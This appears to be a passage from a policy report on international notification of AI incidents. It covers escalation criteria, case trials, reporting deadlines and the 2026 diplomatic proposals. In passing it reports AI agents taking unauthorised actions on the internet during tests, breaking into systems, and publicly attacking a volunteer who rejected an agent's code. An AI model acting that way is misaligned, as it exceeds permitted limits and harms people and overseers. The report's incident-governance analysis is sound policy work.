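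The argument for leaving capability jumps out is that incident rules exist to contain events. Officials can look for the stolen copy after a theft or warn the victim after a break-in, but a capability jump gives them nothing to shut down. It also fails the conditions that Gomez and colleagues set for the always-notify list, because officials usually have months to respond and a model's existence alone does not make severe harm likely. Models set new records so often that notices about them could distract officials from reports of theft. Companies might also resist the whole regime if it treated a successful product as an accident.

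The argument for leaving it out is stronger where the incident rule itself is concerned. A compulsory message to all states would carry the greatest risk of theft and rivalry, and would give most recipients little to do. But the institute's letter shows what happens without any duty. The government got useful figures because companies chose to share them, and the public saw them nine months after the change began. Capability therefore needs a separate, confidential duty that covers unreleased models:

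1. A developer must tell its national authority within 72 hours when tests without safeguards first show that any of its models has crossed a published danger threshold. An outside evaluator must approve the tests in advance.
2. Every three months, a developer must report its best model's loss on a fixed sample of text, its scores on an agreed set of tests, and the share of its research that AI led, under a common definition.
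3. The authority may alert other states if they could strengthen their defences before the model's release. The alert must name the skill and the expected release date, and must leave out the training method.

The quarterly return avoids the hardest drafting problem, because nobody has to decide on the day whether a result is a jump. OpenAI's return at the end of June would have shown progress since February that would have taken more than two and a half years at the old pace, based on the line that Cotra and Denain fitted. Anthropic's would have shown AI leading several per cent of its research, up from less than one per cent, if growth was steady. An official comparing the two returns would have had good reason to ask questions in July. The sample of text would have to stay secret, because a developer could otherwise train on it and report a misleadingly low loss. Each company's figures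 would be comparable only with its own earlier ones because, as Mowshowitz notes, differences in how companies split up text and choose training data change the score.

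## Criteria for all other incidents, and how to test them

An always-notify list of stolen models and break-ins by AI agents misses hackers who direct a chatbot to break into a power company, a terrorist who asks a chatbot for advice, and a companion app that slowly harms some of its users. An AI rule therefore also needs criteria for judging unlisted incidents, like the four questions in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations.

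Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built such a test as a flow chart with eight gates and tried it on ten cases. An assessor takes an incident through the gates in order and stops at the first one that settles the outcome, which is "escalate", "alert" or "discard". "Discard" means that no international message is sent.

### The eight gates

1. Was AI a cause? The assessor discards the incident only with medium or high confidence that AI played no part. If confidence is low, the incident stays in while someone looks for better evidence.
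2. Is the AI system in scope? Some laws exempt military or national security uses. Gomez and colleagues propose no exemptions of their own.
3. Is it expert-level weapons help, theft of weights or loss of control, the three events that need no confirmed harm? Any of them means escalation.
4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents or near misses? If so, the assessor treats them as one incident and adds up the harm.
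5. How severe is the harm? The assessor sorts it into ten categories, from physical injury to damage to democratic norms, and rates each from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Level 4 in any category means escalation.
6. Is it spreading? Confirmed harm in two or more countries means escalation. If harm is still spreading by a route that crosses borders, the assessor escalates when containment needs action abroad or the harm is irreversible, and otherwise sends an alert.
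7. Has an incident that is no longer spreading done permanent damage with consequences abroad? If so, the assessor escalates.
8. Was it a near miss? An alert follows if the harm would have reached level 4 and the same failure could happen in other developers' systems or other countries. The assessor discards everything else.

The health rules keep notification separate from the declaration of an emergency, but in the flow chart a single yes at gate 3, 5, 6 or 7 leads straight to a call for joint action. Whoever has the first, incomplete facts therefore decides whether to mobilise other governments. It would be safer if these gates triggered only a notification, and the body that received it chose between an alert and a joint response.

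Gate 5 also conflicts with the principle that other states should step in only when a national response is not enough, because in the flow chart level 4 harm leads to escalation even if it stays inside one country. In a shorter summary of the same procedure, Gomez and colleagues require cross-border spread as well. That version fits their aims better.

### Ten trials

| Case | Outcome | Main reason |
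|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers use Claude Code for espionage, 2025 | Escalate | Severe harm to infrastructure in several countries |
| Users of xAI's chatbot Grok make sexualised images of real people, 2026 | Escalate | Spread; investigations in 12 jurisdictions |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves a database open, 2026 | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users, 2025 onwards | Escalate | Spread, with irreversible harm |
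| An agent publicly attacks a volunteer who rejected its code, 2026 | Alert | Hazard that could grow |
| Alleged ricin plot in India, 2025 | Discard | No confirmed AI role |
| Reported AI targeting by the Israeli military in Gaza, 2024 | Discard | Military exclusion |
| School shooting in Canada after violent chats with ChatGPT, 2026 | Discard | AI not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-generated propaganda, 2024–2026 | Escalate | Severe harm once added together |
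| Russian-linked websites plant propaganda in AI training data, from 2024 | Escalate | Severe harm; nobody can easily remove it |

The procedure worked best on single, severe events in which AI's part was clear. The near-miss gate also worked well. At Moltbook, security researchers reached about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens (digital keys that let software act for an account) in less than three minutes. Some accounts had permission to use financial services. The company closed the hole within hours, so harm reached only level 2 or 3, but thieves could have pushed it to 4 or 5. When Gomez and colleagues changed the facts so that someone used the tokens to move money, the result became "escalate".

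The three decisions to discard cases are harder to defend. The assessors discarded the military case at Gate 2 by applying exclusions from existing law, although Gate 2 itself contains no exemptions. They rated it the most severe of the ten cases, but the Israeli military disputes the reports. The assessors suggest that the procedure may need a way to refer such cases elsewhere and keep a record of them.

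In the Canadian case, OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, but the company judged that they did not meet its threshold for a credible and imminent risk and did not tell the police. The case failed at gate 1 because the chatbot had not caused the attack. But an American company had information that Canadian police could have used, and passing on such information is close to the purpose of an alert. A message between governments would probably be too slow, and a direct line from developers to foreign police would work better.

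These trials show where the wording causes problems. The same researchers wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results, and no separate panel decided what each outcome should have been, so the trials can't show how often the procedure gives the right answer. The researchers accept that other assessors might judge differently. Their own write-ups differ on the harm to chatbot users, which one puts at level 3 and another at level 4. Officials in different countries will disagree more often than a single team does.

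### Many small harms with one cause

At the peak, Grok's users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or roughly 160,000 a day at that rate. Gomez and colleagues would rate a single image at level 2 or 3. Officials who each handled one complaint would have no reason to tell another country. Neither California's law nor the European definition of a serious incident has a rule for adding such cases together.

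The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at financial firms, does contain a rule for counting smaller incidents together. As Gomez and colleagues describe it, a failure that affects a critical service becomes "major" when it passes set limits, such as 100,000 clients affected, a duration of 24 hours or €100,000 in costs. Every month, firms must check whether smaller failures from the past six months had the same apparent cause and would pass the limits together. Suppose one software fault stops a bank's payments four times in five months, each time affecting 30,000 different customers and costing €40,000. No single failure passes either limit, but together they affect 120,000 customers and cost €160,000, so the bank has to report them as one major incident.

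Gate 4 uses this idea with shorter periods. It allows 30 days for incidents with a shared technical cause, 60 days for a shared kind of use, such as companion chatbots, and 90 days for the same bad behaviour in different companies' models. A developer can usually match only incidents with a shared technical cause, because it does not see its competitors' incidents, so a central body would have to find the other matches.

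The Russian propaganda campaign shows why these periods are too short. Investigators linked its parts months or years after the events, when the periods had run out, and the flow chart has no step for reopening them. The parts also shared an attacker, which is not among the shared causes at gate 4. Drafters could solve both problems by adding a shared attacker to the list and counting the periods from discovery, as with agents' breaches. Six months, as in the financial rule, would be a sensible period.

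Adding incidents together does not help if the severity scale cannot reflect the total. Level 4 describes tangible losses, so distress and humiliation do not qualify, however many people suffer them. The images scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale cannot combine categories. It also does not adjust for the victims' ages, although nearly 10% of the content one group recovered showed minors in sexual activities. Gomez and colleagues concede that the severity gate barely works for this kind of harm, and the images escalated because they spread. Counting the people affected, as the financial rule does, would be cruder but easier to apply.

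Counts can mislead, however, when one database entry covers many cases. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, but almost the whole increase came from two entries that summarised many cases. In the OECD's monitor, they counted one harm in 2024 and four in 2025 after removing duplicates and summaries. A rule that adds harms together must therefore define what counts as one harm, for example one person or one conversation.

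### Harms with no beginning or end

OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of serious mental distress, and there are reports of hospital admissions and deaths. Anthropic found a severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in 1,000 of its Claude conversations, and milder forms in one in 50 to 70. These harms are continuous and occur in many countries, so they always pass gate 6. Escalating them every week would make escalation meaningless, but if officials never escalate them, they will not notice when the harms get worse.

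Gomez and colleagues would trigger notification on an abnormal change in the level of harm, rather than on the harm itself. Banking already treats fraud this way. Some fraud happens every day, so supervisors step in when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. For chatbots, companies and regulators would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and then set tolerances.

The first step is difficult because published accounts of the figures conflict. Gomez and colleagues give OpenAI's figure as 0.07% of weekly users for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts combined, while Mengesha and colleagues quote 0.15% from the same company for signs of suicidal planning or intent alone. The second category is narrower and should not include more users, so at least one description must be inexact, and a tolerance based on such figures would mean little.

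Mengesha and colleagues also compared two years. They scaled OpenAI's 0.15% figure to American users of all chatbots and applied OpenAI's test results on how often its models responded badly. The estimated share of bad responses was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

| American conversations about suicide or self-harm | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
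| All | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| With a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | Almost halved |

The researchers' simulation gave a 59% chance that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew, a 10% chance that both had risen, and a 32% chance that the data were inconclusive. These odds depend on rough guesses about the size of the errors. The improvement comes entirely from OpenAI's models, and the researchers assumed that every other chatbot had improved equally.

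A trigger based on the total would have required a notice in 2025, mainly because chatbots had become more popular, but one based on the share would not. The share is a better basis for notifying other countries, because a sudden rise suggests that an update has made a product worse, and people abroad are probably using the same update. If a new model had slipped from 8% back to 20%, bad responses would have become two and a half times as common, possibly overnight.

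But a trigger based only on change would have treated the 60% share in 2024 as normal. It can also miss gradual worsening. If the share rises by 5% each month, no single month looks alarming, but after a year the share is about 80% higher. Drafters could address both problems by comparing each month with the same month a year earlier and adding a ceiling set by clinicians. A developer would have to notify if the share had risen by half or passed the ceiling.

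Outsiders can sometimes detect such a change without company data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 296 deepfake incidents, in which someone used realistic fake images, audio or video. After adjusting for press attention and the popularity of free deepfake software, it found that the level of incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The unadjusted count did not surge until 2023. The method depends on a weak measure of the software's popularity, the number of programmers who bookmarked it on GitHub, and the researchers found the date with hindsight. The method is useful for checking companies' figures but too slow to serve as a trigger.

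### Help with weapons, and AI-run cyberattacks

Help with a chemical or biological weapon belongs on the always-notify list because, as with stolen weights, the developer cannot see what happens next. "Expert-level assistance" is hard to apply, though, because two reviewers could disagree about whether the same answer was expert-level.

Specialists could settle most of this beforehand by drawing up a confidential list of the steps at which untrained people usually fail. A developer would have to notify when its model gave an unauthorised person correct help with a listed step. Answers that repeat what anyone can easily find would not count, as in California's law, and neither would refused requests. Developers would need a few staff with clearance to see the list. The list would miss routes that the specialists had not thought of, so unlisted cases would go through the criteria test.

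Cyberattacks cannot go on the always-notify list in the same way, because criminals now use AI for many ordinary ones. In the espionage case, Claude found targets and weaknesses, wrote the attack code and extracted data largely by itself, with people stepping in only at key decisions. But the campaign met none of the conditions at gate 3, since Anthropic kept control of the model and disrupted the operation. It escalated because of what the hackers attacked. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the main facts, because the company was the developer, detector, investigator and publisher.

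A trigger based on rates would not work here either. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify the trend in AI-enabled cyberattacks but could not, because attackers do not announce themselves and failed attacks go unreported. The trigger therefore has to assess each event individually, based on who the victims are and where they are.

### A shorter test, on the model of "two of four"

An official may be unable to work through eight gates and ten categories of harm in 48 hours. The draft below keeps the form of Annex 2. It applies once there is some evidence that an AI system contributed to an event. Until then, the case stays open and the authority asks the likely developers to check their records.

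| Question | One of these is enough for a yes |
|---|---|
| Is it serious? | A death or serious injury, or a real prospect of many; an intrusion into a hospital, utility, bank or government system; harm to 100,000 people or more |
| Is it unusual? | A model did something that its developer's tests had rated beyond it; a safeguard failed in a way new to the developer |
| Does it involve another country? | A known victim, attacker or computer abroad |
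| Could it happen again elsewhere? | The same method would probably work on other companies' systems or with their models |

An incident requires notification if the answers to at least two questions are yes. The criteria omit Annex 2's question about travel and trade restrictions, which officials struggled to answer. The question about other countries covers only known facts, because leading chatbots have users almost everywhere and the answer to "could it spread abroad?" would always be yes.

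The espionage campaign and the alleged ricin plot show how the two procedures compare.

| Case | Eight gates | Two of four |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Escalate at gate 5, or at gate 6 if the harm first looks milder | Notify: serious, and involves other countries |
| Ricin plot, AI role unknown | Discard at gate 1 | No notification yet; case stays open |
| Ricin plot, chatbot's help confirmed | Escalate at gate 3 | Notify: serious, and could happen again elsewhere |

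Both procedures cover the espionage. An assessor using the eight gates has to consider its cause, scope, type, history, category and severity, while an official using the four questions can stop as soon as Anthropic reports intrusions into infrastructure in two countries. The four questions also have a more modest result, a notification, which leaves other governments to decide whether they need to act together.

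The ricin plot shows the difference between them more clearly. Indian police had arrested a doctor who already knew some toxicology and had seized chemicals, but no public evidence showed that AI had helped. Under the wording of gate 1, low confidence should have kept the case in. Gomez and colleagues discarded it, then asked whether the procedure needs a "hold for investigation" status. It does, because the police and the developer could read the suspect's chat history and find out whether AI had helped. What the suspect learned would also remain dangerous after the arrest. If the history showed that a chatbot had supplied real help, the event would be on the always-notify list, and the four questions would only confirm that it should be notified.

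The shorter test also has a serious flaw. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write love letters to a victim in another country. Two answers are yes, because the victim is abroad and the same trick would work with any chatbot, so a government has to notify a romance scam. Drafters could require at least one yes to come from the questions about seriousness and unusualness. That would remove only one of the eleven combinations of answers that lead to notification, but probably most of the events that would be notified. Continuous harms to chatbot users would also pass the test every week, and they should go through the reports on abnormal changes instead.

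### What false alarms cost

Suppose officials assess 1,000 AI events in a year and 20 of them deserve notification, though nobody knows the true figure. If officials perform as the health focal points did in the study by Haustein and colleagues, with 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity, they will report 16 of the 20. They will also report 490 of the other 980, so about one in 32 of their 506 reports will be warranted.

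If a clearer rule raised specificity to 95%, officials would wrongly report only 49 of the 980. Total reports would fall to 65, and about one in four would be warranted.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Reports | Warranted | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 38% | 627 | 19 | 1 |
| 80% | 50% | 506 | 16 | 4 |
| 80% | 95% | 65 | 16 | 4 |
| 60% | 99% | 22 | 12 | 8 |

The top row uses the rates from Edelstein and colleagues' replay of past disease outbreaks. The bottom row shows what can happen if drafters tighten a rule too far. That rule produces 43 fewer reports than the one above it, but misses four more events that other countries needed to know about. The reduction in reports would not be worth it if one of those four events were an attack on hospitals in several countries.

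At this volume, false alarms take up fairly little staff time. If each takes an official two days, 490 of them need 980 working days, or between four and five people for a year. The greater risk is that officials will skim an important report after reading 30 pointless ones in a row.

The number of events that someone has to assess matters even more. If 100,000 events went through the test and still only 20 deserved notification, there would be about 50,000 reports at 50% specificity and 5,000 at 95%, so even a good test would overwhelm the people who receive the reports. A rule needs a simple entry condition, such as evidence of harm to someone outside the company or of a failed safeguard, so that people assess hundreds of events rather than every odd output.

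These totals are illustrative because the rates come from very few cases. The 50% specificity rests on four disease events. One more correct answer would have raised it to 75% and cut the 506 reports to 261, while one fewer would have lowered it to 25% and raised the reports to 751. Everyday AI events may also be easier to dismiss than cases written for a study. The ten trials of the eight gates give no rates because nobody independently decided the correct answers.

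### Testing a draft before adoption

The most direct way to get better estimates of sensitivity and specificity is to have many officials assess invented cases, on a larger scale than in the health study. To measure a specificity of about 50% to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, testers need 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96 cases that do not deserve notification. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% with the same precision, they need about 61 cases that do. If 80 people each assessed 20 cases, each of the 157 cases would get about ten independent answers.

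The participants should include security staff and lawyers from AI companies, who would be the first to apply the rule. Most of the cases should be routine, because a test full of dramatic events would not measure false alarms well. Some should come in pairs that differ in a single fact, such as whether the victim was abroad, so that the results show how much weight people give to each question. A separate panel would decide the correct answers before the test. If the panel members disagree about a case, the wording probably needs work.

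AI models could help sort large numbers of cases, but they should not set the correct answers. Mengesha and colleagues compared a model with human assessors on two questions, and its answers fell within the range of the humans' disagreements. They caution that the comparison was too small to have statistical weight. Gomez and colleagues cite a 20% disagreement between model and human ratings of severity, which they consider too high for decisions that trigger a response.

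Written cases give participants all the facts at once, whereas in a table-top exercise people play their own roles while an organiser releases the facts in stages. For the Moltbook case, a company's night staff might receive an email from a stranger who says that the database is open. An hour later they learn that it holds tokens, and then that some of the accounts can move money. By morning an engineer has secured the database, and a colleague playing the company's lawyer argues that there is nothing to report because nobody was harmed. Organisers can record how long a decision took, who had to approve it and which questions nobody could answer.

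Gomez and colleagues modelled their trials on such exercises and asked what evidence was available at different times. They recommend repeating the trials with policymakers, developers and members of the public. Exercises are good at exposing a missing phone number or an unclear sentence. They are much worse at predicting whether companies would report a real incident honestly, because reporting in an exercise does not affect a company's share price.

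Replaying real incidents avoids invented facts, provided that the assessors use only what people knew at the time, but a fair sample is hard to find. Public databases rely mostly on the press, and researchers can rarely check them against compulsory reports. Abraham and colleagues were able to check the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database because California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and to declare the miles driven each year.

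The database contained zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts were barely correlated, at 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. Allowing for a two-month delay in press coverage raised the correlation only to 0.20, which could still be due to chance. The researchers also used each source separately to assign every month a phase, such as "rare" or "rapid expansion". The two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was therefore (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.06.

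Part of the mismatch comes from differences in what the two records cover. The state counts every collision, however minor, whereas journalists write about deaths and lawsuits. The database also includes supervised Tesla cars, which the researchers removed only for a later step. They also count 85 months of data, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74. These problems are too small to explain the whole gap between the two records. Testing a draft rule on past incidents drawn from press reports would therefore show how it handles the events that journalists found interesting.

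The mileage figures matter as much as the collisions, because incident rates can't be calculated without them. The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while the number per million miles appeared to fall, though that decline was not statistically significant. Calculating a rate for AI incidents likewise requires the number of conversations or agent runs.

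Developers' own records would provide a better sample. Before adopting a rule, a government could ask several companies for a random selection of their internal security and safety reports, including trivial ones, and have officials apply the draft rule to them. Of these methods, only this one can estimate how many reports the rule would produce in a year. Companies might refuse. They might also select reports that make them look good, so an outside auditor should draw the sample.

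None of this reveals events that nobody recorded, and testers can estimate those only by comparing independent sources. This has been done in aviation, where a study described in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the American regulator's reporting systems. At least ten other systems supplement the main one, and air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports. For AI, testers could compare developers' notifications with those from victims, security firms and cloud providers. If victims kept reporting break-ins that no developer had mentioned, officials would know that the trigger was failing or that companies were ignoring it.

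## Who reports to whom, how fast and with what information

The draft clauses on stolen models and AI agents require a company to notify its national authority, which must then notify other states. They do not specify which authority a company should notify if it operates in many countries, where that authority should send the international notice, or how long it has to send it.

Governments answered most of these questions for nuclear accidents in the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The state with jurisdiction over the damaged facility must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and the states that may be affected, even if a private company runs the facility. It may notify those states directly or through the agency, which then informs other states. Every state must keep a contact point open at all hours. The convention sets no deadline in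 hours and does not require countries that receive the fallout to report it.

### Who must report

Making one state responsible for reporting is less risky for nuclear accidents because other countries can measure fallout themselves. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance, at levels too low to harm people there. No state had reported a release, but scientists used the readings to trace the cloud back towards the southern Urals. No instrument can detect a stolen model this way, so an AI notification rule needs more than one party to report incidents.

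| Who could report | What they know | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, or whoever runs the agent | The theft or the agent's actions, from their own records | Harm elsewhere, and anything in records nobody has checked |
| The state where the company is based | What the company reports, plus police and intelligence findings | Anything the company keeps back |
| The state where the harm occurs | The victim and the damage | The cause |

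All three should have to report, each on what it can see. Duplicate reports are a minor problem, and two reports on one event can connect a harm to its cause. If a government had immediately reported the attack on Hugging Face to an international office, the office could have asked the few companies capable of building such an agent to check their records, without waiting five days for OpenAI to come forward. WHO similarly asks states to verify press reports.

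A company should report to the state where it is based. If that state has not joined the scheme, the company should report to a participating state where it sells or runs its models. The EU already works this way, as OpenAI's notice to the EU authorities showed. This covers American developers without their government's agreement, but it works less well for models that a company uses only internally.

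The national authority also needs a deadline, because health ministries often delay notifications while they wait for other offices to approve them. Drafters could give it 24 hours, after which the company's report would go to the other states automatically unless a named official had objected in writing. Officials could then no longer block a report by doing nothing, as they can under the usual procedure.

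### Who should receive the report

| Recipient | Are the US and China members? | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other states, directly | Either could take part | The sender chooses who learns what | No office sees all the reports |
| The network of AI safety institutes | US only | Staff who can test models | Built for joint research, not emergencies |
| OECD | US only | Agreed definitions and an incident monitor | Built for statistics and policy |
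| A UN body | Both | Almost every state belongs | Slow, and too many readers for secrets |
| A new body | Not known | Could have exactly the powers it needs | Years away, and the US objects |

The network of AI safety institutes was set up in 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members understand the technology best, but some also run dangerous tests. If the network had been receiving incident reports when agents in the British institute's test took unauthorised actions on the internet, the institute would have been both the sender and a recipient of the report.

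The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, stressed the importance of coordinated incident reporting at a summit in New Delhi in February, according to dig.watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The OECD's common framework could supply the fields for the incident report form, whichever office receives it.

In July, 170 countries took part in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and the next round is due in May 2027. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), co-written with Costa Rica's science minister, says developers should report incidents "that arise after deployment". Read literally, that would leave out most of the 2026 break-ins, because they happened in tests.

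Several leaders want a new institution. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten requirements (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*). In September, the President of Finland published a call for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such an institution might be the right body to receive reports on capability, but a notification system can start without it.

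The nuclear arrangement is the better model to start with. A state would send its message straight to the states affected and copy it to a small office inside an existing organisation. The office would keep the contact list, match reports that share a cause, and ask states to check unconfirmed stories, but it would have no power over companies. Without the office, 24 participating states would need 276 separate two-way channels.

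### When the clock starts

A reporting deadline can run from the event, from its detection, or from the end of an assessment. OpenAI took weeks to detect the incident involving the Australian government statistics portal, so a deadline running from detection would have started weeks later than one running from the event. The date on which OpenAI finished its assessment is not public. If the assessment took six weeks from detection, about as long as Anthropic needed to correct its first account of its own incidents, a deadline running from the end of the assessment would have started another six weeks later.

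| The 72 hours start | Start date | Notice due | Days after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent reached the portal | 18 June | 21 June | 3 |
| When OpenAI detected it | 11 August | 14 August | 57 |
| When a six-week assessment ended | 22 September | 25 September | 99 |

OpenAI could not have met the earliest deadline, which would have passed 51 days before it discovered the event. A company that is already late has an extra reason to keep quiet. The latest deadline would have fallen one day after the public found out, and it also lets a company postpone its notice by continuing to investigate.

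The reporting deadline should therefore run from detection, but that puts no pressure on companies to look for incidents. Every report should give the dates of the event and its detection. Regulators could then see that OpenAI took 54 days to notice this event and compare that with other developers' figures.

Events that are not on the always-notify list still need some assessment. In the Australian case, the International Health Regulations' combined limit of 72 hours would also set a deadline of 14 August. EU rules require financial firms to report a computer failure within four hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of noticing it.

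The 72 hours allowed in the draft clauses is a long time if a thief is still copying files. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires a brief early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 and a final report within a month. An AI rule could split the duty the same way when a stolen copy may still be moving or an agent may still be active, and keep 72 hours as the deadline for the fuller notice. If the national authority then took its full 24 hours to pass on the early warning, other states would have it two days after detection.

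Reporting deadlines should be set in hours and include weekends. If staff find a theft on a Friday evening, a 72-hour deadline falls on Monday evening, while a deadline of three working days falls on Wednesday.

### What the first report contains

The nuclear convention lists what a state must supply as far as it can:

- the time, place and nature of the accident, and the facility involved;
- the "assumed or established" cause;
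- what is escaping, and how much;
- the weather, which determines where it will go;
- the measurements and protective steps taken so far.

The word "assumed" matters because it allows a state to report its best guess and correct it later.

Most of this information has an equivalent in AI. Instead of the weather, a company could report what determines where the danger may spread next, such as the passwords an agent holds, the websites it has used, or the cloud provider that received a stolen file.

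| Message | Contents | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, within 24 hours if the danger may be continuing | What happened and when; which dangerous skill the model has; whether it is still going on; whom to call | Affected states and the office |
| Notice, within 72 hours | Victims and countries known so far; the date of detection; steps taken; what others should check | The same |
| Updates, at least every four weeks | Corrections, new victims, the cause once known | The same |
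| Final report, within 60 days of the incident's end | Cause, repairs and lessons | All participating states |

The intervals for updates and the final report come from the European Code of Practice. The warning can be very short. A developer that discovered a model theft on Monday might write: "Someone copied the weights of a listed model to an outside server on Saturday night. The model is very good at finding software flaws. We do not know who has it. We have closed the connection and are looking for other copies. Our duty officer will answer this number at any hour." An engineer could write that in ten minutes, and a hospital's security team could act on it.

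A report should leave out facts that would help attackers more than defenders, such as the details of an unrepaired flaw, how the developer trained the model, and the text of any dangerous answer. If a chatbot gave real help with a biological weapon, other governments need to know that it did and which group received the help, but not the instructions. The location of a stolen copy of a model should go only to the country that can seize it, if to anyone.

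Unrepaired flaws are the most difficult case. If two dozen governments had received a detailed alert about the Artifactory flaws before the maker repaired the program, their intelligence services could have used it to break into other customers' systems, and so could criminals if it leaked. It is safer to tell the maker at once and send other states an alert that gives only the product's name and a precaution, such as disconnecting it from the internet. Attackers could learn where to look from the name alone, so the alert should wait for the repair unless agents or criminals are already using the flaw elsewhere.

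Security teams already label messages using the Traffic Light Protocol, which tells recipients how widely they may share them. Messages marked red are only for the people addressed, while those marked clear can be shared with anyone. AI incident reports could carry the same labels. The nuclear convention is less precise, but it lets a state supply information in confidence.

### When an alert is enough

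An alert is enough when each recipient can act on its own, for example by repairing a program, warning a victim or checking its logs. A joint response is necessary when something is still running or spreading and no single state can stop it. Most of the known agent incidents of 2026 were over before the company involved discovered them, so alerts would have been enough.

Every report could go out as an alert, so that whoever sends the first report does not make that choice. Any state that received it could then ask for a joint call, and the office would have to arrange one within 24 hours. A mistaken alert would take up an hour or two of a few officials' time. A state that needed help would not first have to persuade the developer's home country to declare an emergency.

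### The negotiations of 2026

No government has proposed binding rules as specific as these. The proposals on the table are all voluntary.

| Date | Proposal | Supporters | On incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | G20 innovation ministers' statement | G20 members | Not among its six themes |
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | "Shared reporting" of serious safety incidents |
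| 28 October | Singapore's pilot | Singapore; others are considering it | Common categories and a secure exchange |
| 9 November | Paris Declaration | Nine states and nine companies | Timely sharing; a mechanism to be explored |
| 12 November | UK–Norway statement | Britain and Norway | None, only an exchange of knowledge about risks |
| 30 November | Manchester Compact | Britain, for agreement in 2027 | Developers "quick to report incidents" |

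Singapore's proposal for a voluntary pilot is the most practical. Wong presented it at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. According to AsiaOne, participants would agree on incident categories and what information to share, exchange reports securely, and find out what works before considering anything wider. Small groups of countries from different regions would lead the work. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that any exchange would respect security and commercial secrets, and that governments and businesses that use AI could report as well as developers. After the meeting, Norway and Finland announced expert talks among interested countries, but they gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

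Norway can keep the subject under discussion when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027. It will make frontier AI safety its main priority as chair, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Its November agreement with Britain, set out in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), provides for the two countries' AI institutes to exchange knowledge of advanced systems' capabilities and risks, but creates no legal obligations.

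In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The last category would include events that precede any harm, which California's law mostly does not cover. The information could pass between companies and governments, between governments, or between companies. But the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

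The list of signatories is still growing. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, lists six states. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day, bringing the total to nine. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. Singapore is also not on the list. Only five of the nine states were among the first to sign the September call, and the two lists together contain 24 countries.

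Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI with four safeguards, one of which covers openness about risks and prompt reporting of incidents. The Prime Minister's Office promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the G20 meets in Miami. Ministers have not said whether the standards will define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. A Foreign Office minister told Parliament that the government would publish its full G20 priorities only after the Miami meeting (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

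The United States asked G20 members in September not to create new AI oversight bodies, while Canada signalled that it would argue for more attention to safety, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). The ministers' statement that followed, summarised in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), covers innovation, skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris discussions in November, but the United States did not sign.

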